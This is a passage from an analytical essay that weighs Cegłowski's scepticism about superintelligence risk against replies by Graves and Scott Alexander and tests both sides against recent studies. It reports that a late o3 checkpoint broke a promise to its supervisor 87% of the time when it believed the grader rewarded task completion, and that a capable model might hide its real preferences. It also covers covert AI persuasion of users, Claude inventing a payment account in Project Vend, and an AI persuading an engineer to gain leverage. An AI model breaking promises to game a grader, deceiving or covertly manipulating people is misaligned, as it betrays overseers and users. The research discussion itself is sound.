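These participants were in a paid study that presented them with a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that had to find chances to persuade people during everyday use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks, and after four weeks split them at random into three groups. One group kept the ordinary chatbot for another eight weeks. In the second, the chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment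 to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved support for a specific basic income proposal by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change could easily be chance, although a broader three-question scale showed a small effect. The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics for everyone. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did mention it, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

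The rarity of these conversations doesn't explain everything, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many and were no more persuaded. Members of the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

This is the best evidence for Cegłowski's side, because a chatbot that could argue very well had little influence when it had to wait for an opening and stay inconspicuous. In a separate test, the same two models shifted opinion on basic income a lot in one conversation, so they didn't lack the ability to persuade. But Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be restrained, and they say a company could gain more influence by pushing harder or by training a model to persuade, at a greater risk of discovery.

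Both experiments also measured average opinion across many people. An AI seeking leverage might need to persuade only one engineer with the right password, and it could choose whom to approach. Neither experiment tested persuasion of a chosen individual, or asked anyone to act seriously against their own interests.

### Agents that run shops and hire people

Graves also suggested that an AI could earn money and pay people to act for it. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025 with Project Vend, in which its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and asked people from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, to fill the shelves. It was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, but the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked,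 and for a while told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

A second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, largely stopped the losses, though staff could still talk the system into bad deals. Models have improved much since then, so Project Vend is weak evidence about what an agent could do now. But it does show that an AI without a body can direct physical work if people are willing to do it.

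RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book and pay people for errands, which closely matches Graves's TaskRabbit example. But the site shows only that agents have a way to hire people. An agent still needs money and a plan that works.

### The current case for limited leverage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful version of Cegłowski's case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People became powerful by accumulating technology, while their brains changed little. An advanced AI would therefore face people who have their own tools, institutions and AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety depends on how much power people give AI.

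Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they think human limitations matter as much as they do in chess in few real-world tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that one such limitation is how fast a person can compose a reply. This weakens the reasoning behind the prediction but doesn't refute the prediction, since people give up nothing by changing a survey answer. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to using small charitable gifts as a test, because people often give willingly.

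They could also object that the contest was lopsided, because the relevant opponent is a person with an AI to help, and nobody in these experiments played that role. The debaters had to type every word themselves and couldn't paste in text from an AI. The basic income experiment fits their wider argument that a technology's performance in a test is a poor guide to its effects in ordinary use.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects far more from AI than the sceptics do, but he also sees limits to what it can do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he asks what extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, and names five things that hold it back. First, cells, machines and people work at their own speed. Second, data may be missing. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful mind could not predict them much better than a weaker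 one. Fourth, laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change get in the way. Fifth, some things are physically impossible.

The human limit on this list constrained the covert chatbot, because its users decided what to talk about. The tie between the slowed-down AI and the debaters is evidence that a machine loses much of its advantage when it has to work at a human pace. Amodei expects such limits to matter less over time as AI finds ways around them, much as the Australians eventually turned to fences. He thinks powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Persuasion experiments can't test that forecast, because it depends largely on how quickly laboratories and clinical trials can run.

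## Machine motives, the outside view and Scott Alexander's reply

A machine with great power over people would endanger them only if it had a reason to use that power against them. Cegłowski's remaining inside arguments are about what an AI would want and whether engineers could make it want the right things.

### Complex motivations and the idle roommate

Cegłowski uses the argument from complex motivations against the orthogonality thesis. That thesis is usually illustrated by the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that runs a paperclip factory, becomes enormously capable and tries to fill the universe with paperclips. As Cegłowski describes it, you could have a rewarding conversation with it about Shakespeare, and it would still turn you into paperclips for the iron in your body. He doesn't believe this, because he thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that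 this may be part of what being intelligent means. He thinks a real paperclip maximiser would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them online.

His next example is a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around smoking cannabis and playing the video game World of Warcraft. Cegłowski concludes that intelligence doesn't bring ambition, and that an AI might use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies.

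The two arguments are hard to reconcile. The roommate, a brilliant man who wants only to play a video game, is a fairly good example of high intelligence serving a simple aim, which is possible under the orthogonality thesis but unlikely according to the first argument. He is better evidence against a different assumption, that an intelligent agent will pursue its goal as hard as it can.

Graves replies that an AI would need a complicated understanding of the world and complicated plans, but its goal could be simple. A corporation trying to maximise its net present value, for example, has a simple aim but an elaborate organisation. He imagines a machine that rates each plan by how many paperclips it expects to get. Given a choice between writing poetry and building a factory, it will choose the factory, however eloquently somebody argues for the poetry. Complicated goals would not make a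 machine safe either, because they need not be humane. Almost any goal, including writing poems about paperclips, is also easier to achieve if nobody switches the machine off.

Graves agrees that people aren't maximisers, and sees the roommate as a hopeful sign that engineers could build an AI with limited aims. He doubts they will do so by default. Maximising is easier to specify mathematically than laziness, and companies profit from systems that solve more problems, so nobody has much reason to build an AI like the roommate.

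This is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis, which claims only that such minds are possible. But Cegłowski wrote "likely", and the paperclip example can't show what is likely, because Graves stipulates how his machine rates its plans. Developers of today's language models train a network and then find out how it behaves, rather than writing a goal into it as Graves does.

Scott Alexander disagrees with Cegłowski about human nature in *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk*, a parody published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 1 April 2017. He writes that even a very dull villager fits farm work, prayer, music and courtship into one morning, and that only a genius limits himself to a single mania. His examples are Alexander the Great, who he says would have gone on conquering at a hundred and twenty, and Newton, who never fell in love and devoted himself first to calculus and later to running the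 Mint. He reasons that if one prodigy could spend his life making guineas, another might make paperclips.

Newton is a poor example of a narrow genius, since he also worked on alchemy, as Cegłowski's talk mentions. The larger problem is that both men argue from human examples. The roommate proves that a very intelligent mind can be idle, and a truly obsessed genius would prove that one can be narrow, but neither example shows how common such motives would be in machines. People of every level of intelligence have bodies that get hungry and tired, and brains with the same evolutionary history. Cegłowski's own third premise is that minds without that history could be very different.

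### Slavic pessimism

In the argument from Slavic pessimism, Cegłowski says, "We can't build anything right. We can't even build a secure webcam." He mentions Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software, where somebody exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. Even code that experts have audited and used for years can contain crippling errors. He therefore sees no hope of programming values that would stay fixed while an AI rewrote itself thousands of times, especially if engineers got only one chance.

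This is a strong objection to a particular remedy, but if powerful AI is possible and nobody can make it safe, people have more to fear. Incompetence would be reassuring only if it also stopped anyone from building a powerful AI, and Cegłowski's examples suggest it would not. Insecure webcams work well enough for people to buy them, and the flawed Ethereum contract worked well enough to attract a fortune.

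Graves accepts the objection to the remedy as a good reason not to try to "solve ethics" in one go, and to work instead on systems that do limited tasks, have little effect on anything else and let people correct them. Somebody still has to write the software for these more modest aims, so Cegłowski's pessimism applies to them too.

### The outside arguments

In the second half of the talk, Cegłowski turns from the claim to the people who fear superintelligence. He thinks they show signs that they shouldn't be believed, much as the robed visitors do in his UFO example. Most of his complaints fall into five groups.

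Cegłowski argues that belief in superintelligence resembles religion. The imagined AI is all-powerful, all-knowing, and either benevolent or the Devil, and believers feel great urgency and need money. He counts four routes to immortality in their ideas: medical nanotechnology, scanning the brain into a computer, reconstructing the dead from other people's memories, and restoring a backup if we already live in a simulation. Graves answers that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that one has to look at arguments and results to tell them apart. He adds that a person can worry about AI and still think that nanotechnology won't work and that conquering the galaxy is a waste of effort.

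Cegłowski also complains of grandiosity. If the future might hold a hundred billion billion lives, then a one-in-a-billion chance of saving it is worth a hundred billion lives on average, which is more than everyone now alive, and nothing else seems worth working on. Cegłowski compares this to communism, whose defenders excused everyday misery because they were fixing the world. The warning about tiny probabilities is fair, but many people who worry about AI don't think the probability is tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent. That figure is an opinion, but anyone who shares it has reason to worry about the people already alive.

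Cegłowski thinks the most serious problem is what he calls "AI cosplay", in which believers start to behave like the machine they fear. Bostrom lists six skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, social manipulation and hacking, and Cegłowski thinks some people in Silicon Valley treat the list as a plan for themselves. His main example is Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator and now chief executive of OpenAI. He compares the believers to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who mistake their own flashlight shadows on the tent for a monster.

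Alexander answered a similar charge in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), also on Slate Star Codex. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had argued that technology billionaires imagine a ruthless AI because they are ruthless themselves. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that anyone who hunts for resemblances will find them. He showed that the same method could explain black holes as the invention of superstar physicists who suck up all the university's money. His reply shows that Cegłowski's shadow on the tent isn't evidence about machines. Cegłowski's other point, that manipulating people is wrong and will provoke a backlash, could still be true however dangerous AI is. Graves agrees about the manipulation but doubts that people who work on AI safety are any worse than other engineers.

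Cegłowski's two other complaints contain claims that researchers can test. He says the fear of superintelligence leads people to neglect present harms, and quotes John Rich's warning that many people will die of cholera if everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains. He also calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Without experiments to correct them, he says, people can reason their way to absurd conclusions, and the more outlandish the idea, the more other enthusiasts admire it. Graves concedes that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is a huge problem.

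### Epistemic learned helplessness

Cegłowski borrows his main reason for trusting the outside view from Alexander, who published *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) more than three years before the talk. Alexander had found both crank histories and their rebuttals completely convincing. In the slightly edited version on Slate Star Codex, he explains why ignoring such arguments can be rational. If false arguments sound as convincing to you as true ones, being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true, so you should keep your earlier opinion.

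The reasoning follows Bayes' rule. You multiply your prior odds for a claim by the ratio of how often true claims of that type convince you to how often false ones do. If you start at 1 percent and the ratio is one, you stay at 1 percent, however brilliant the argument. If true claims convince you three times as often as false ones, you should go up to about 3 percent.

Cegłowski applies Alexander's conclusion more broadly than Alexander does. Alexander calls this helplessness a useful "social safety valve" most of the time, and thinks most people are right not to let clever talkers argue them into strange beliefs. But he says his own is limited to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and that elsewhere he usually trusts his reason. He is also glad that some people never develop it, because although they are more likely to become terrorists or follow cranks, only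 they can discover that something basic is wrong.

The essay doesn't tell readers to dismiss AI risk, either. On ancient history, Alexander deferred to professors of archaeology, who overwhelmingly rejected the cranks, but someone who tried to defer to AI experts would have found them divided. Graves lists ten established researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, as evidence that the concern looks respectable even from the outside.

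### Alexander's parody

*G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk* is written as a lost manuscript by Chesterton, an early twentieth-century English essayist who loved paradox and converted to Catholicism. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote about machines that evolve, stands in for Bostrom, and Cegłowski appears as "the Polish bookmark magnate".

Alexander first answers Cegłowski's remark that there is something unpleasant about AI alarmism. He says Jeremiah's neighbours no doubt found it unpleasant when he foretold the fall of Jerusalem, but the city still fell. He answers the comparison of AI to a genie by pointing out that flying carpets and breathing underwater also come from the *Arabian Nights*, and people now have aeroplanes and scuba gear. He writes that it is reasonable to doubt that the Wright brothers will fly because Leonardo da Vinci couldn't, but madness to doubt it because Daedalus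 flew in a myth.

That last contrast is the best thing in the parody, because it separates good outside evidence from bad. Leonardo's failure is evidence of how hard flying is, whereas the myth of Daedalus is only a story. The comparison with a genie is therefore worthless as evidence. The comparison with the visitors in robes still counts, because it rests on real forecasts that failed, which are more like Leonardo's failure than the Daedalus myth. People have often predicted that the world was about to be transformed, and Graves admits that most of them were wrong and that many harmed themselves.

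After the passage about single-minded geniuses, Alexander answers the accusation that believers ignore the poor. He writes that Bill Gates, who worries about AI, has given two billion "pounds" (the parody uses mock-English currency) to fight malaria. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky founded an organisation that directed sixty million to the same cause, and Alexander himself gave seventy-five hundred. "If the hardest-headed critic has done the same, I shall eat my hat," he writes. The next day he added in a footnote that Cegłowski wanted to clarify that he does give to charity.

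These gifts show that a person can take AI risk seriously and still care about other problems. They are weaker evidence about believers in general, because Alexander picked the donors and Gates might have fought malaria whatever he thought about AI. Cegłowski was also complaining about poverty in California and surveillance by his own industry, which malaria donations don't reduce.

Alexander also responds to Rich's line about drains. He had gone on a medical mission to Haiti during its cholera epidemic, and he finds it odd to hear from someone who has never fought cholera that his philosophy stops him from fighting it. He argues that the ancients sacrificed to Apollo to keep off plague, and that people learned to fix drains instead only because Aristotle, Descartes and Robert Hooke had contemplated the infinite. This history is very compressed, but he is right that practical knowledge often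 begins as speculation. That doesn't settle how many people should be speculating at any one time, and Rich's line only warns against everybody doing it. Cegłowski's complaint is also about speculation that nobody can check, and Hooke could check some of his with a microscope.

Alexander ends by advising people who reject thinking machines for reminding them of God to look around until a plumber reminds them of God too. In the comments he admitted that the real Chesterton would probably have been "totally against all of this". The only inside argument he answers is the one from complex motivations. He never mentions Hawking's cat, the emus or the chip designers on their island, so the parody doesn't help settle whether intelligence gives a machine power over people.

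### What is left of the outside view

Graves objects more generally that outside arguments work equally well against true and false ideas. You can insult a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but only the second clown's claim implies that 0 = 1. Suppose the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that his work would save a billion lives. Hardly anyone in history could truthfully have said that, so someone taking the outside view would have dismissed him along with the boasters.

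"Just as well" is too strong. If cultish behaviour is more common among people with false beliefs, it is some evidence against their beliefs, and Graves himself says we should take it into account. He thinks it stops mattering much once we have heard the arguments. That is true for a listener who can tell good arguments from bad, but Cegłowski wanted an outside view because he couldn't. Borlaug is also an easy case, because a doubter could have tested his wheat by planting it. Graves is worried about claims that are too dangerous to test that way, where a rule that misses every true exception could be fatal.

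When nobody can check an argument, the outside view still gives good reason to discount agreement among the people who know it best. Readers who find an early step of a long argument weak stop reading, whether or not the argument is right, so those who know every step are mostly people who found every step convincing. To them, each sceptic seems to be wrong about something that nearly all well-informed people accept.

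But distrusting an argument for danger isn't a reason to believe in safety. One reader of the talk pointed out that the physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, rather than mocking the idea, because everyone's life depended on the answer. Someone who started with a small but real doubt that AI is safe, and who can't judge the case for risk, should keep that doubt. The sensible response is to look for parts of the dispute that can be tested, and researchers have tested two of them since 2016.

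### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The complaint about distraction became much more prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how the public debates such risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims about extinction sounded "closer to a religion than research".

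Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

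Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which they considered more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

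This is good evidence that alarming headlines don't push other worries out of readers' minds, at least for a few minutes. But Cegłowski was talking about what the people who run the technology industry do with their careers and money over many years, which an experiment with headlines can't measure.

### An experiment on machine motives

Cegłowski's claim that the subject is closed to experiment has held up less well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated what an AI model is trying to do. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's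 behaviour looks exactly the same either way.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by giving copies of the same model opposite false beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences. The researchers then had each copy promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and gave it a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

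The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader would reward.

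The late model did not develop the rich inner life that Cegłowski expected of a complex mind, or at least not one that made it keep its word. But nobody had told it to put the grader above its developers, so the result also supports his pessimism about building things right. The model isn't a paperclip maximiser either, since wanting to please an examiner is a familiar human motive. The experiment doesn't show whether the model values high scores for their own sake or seeks them for some other purpose, and the model might behave differently outside programming.

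The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so Højmark and colleagues can't say how strong the tendency is in models that have had safety training, let alone in a superintelligence. They also needed many attempts to get the method to work reliably. They warn that a more capable model might notice that somebody had implanted its beliefs and hide its real preferences.
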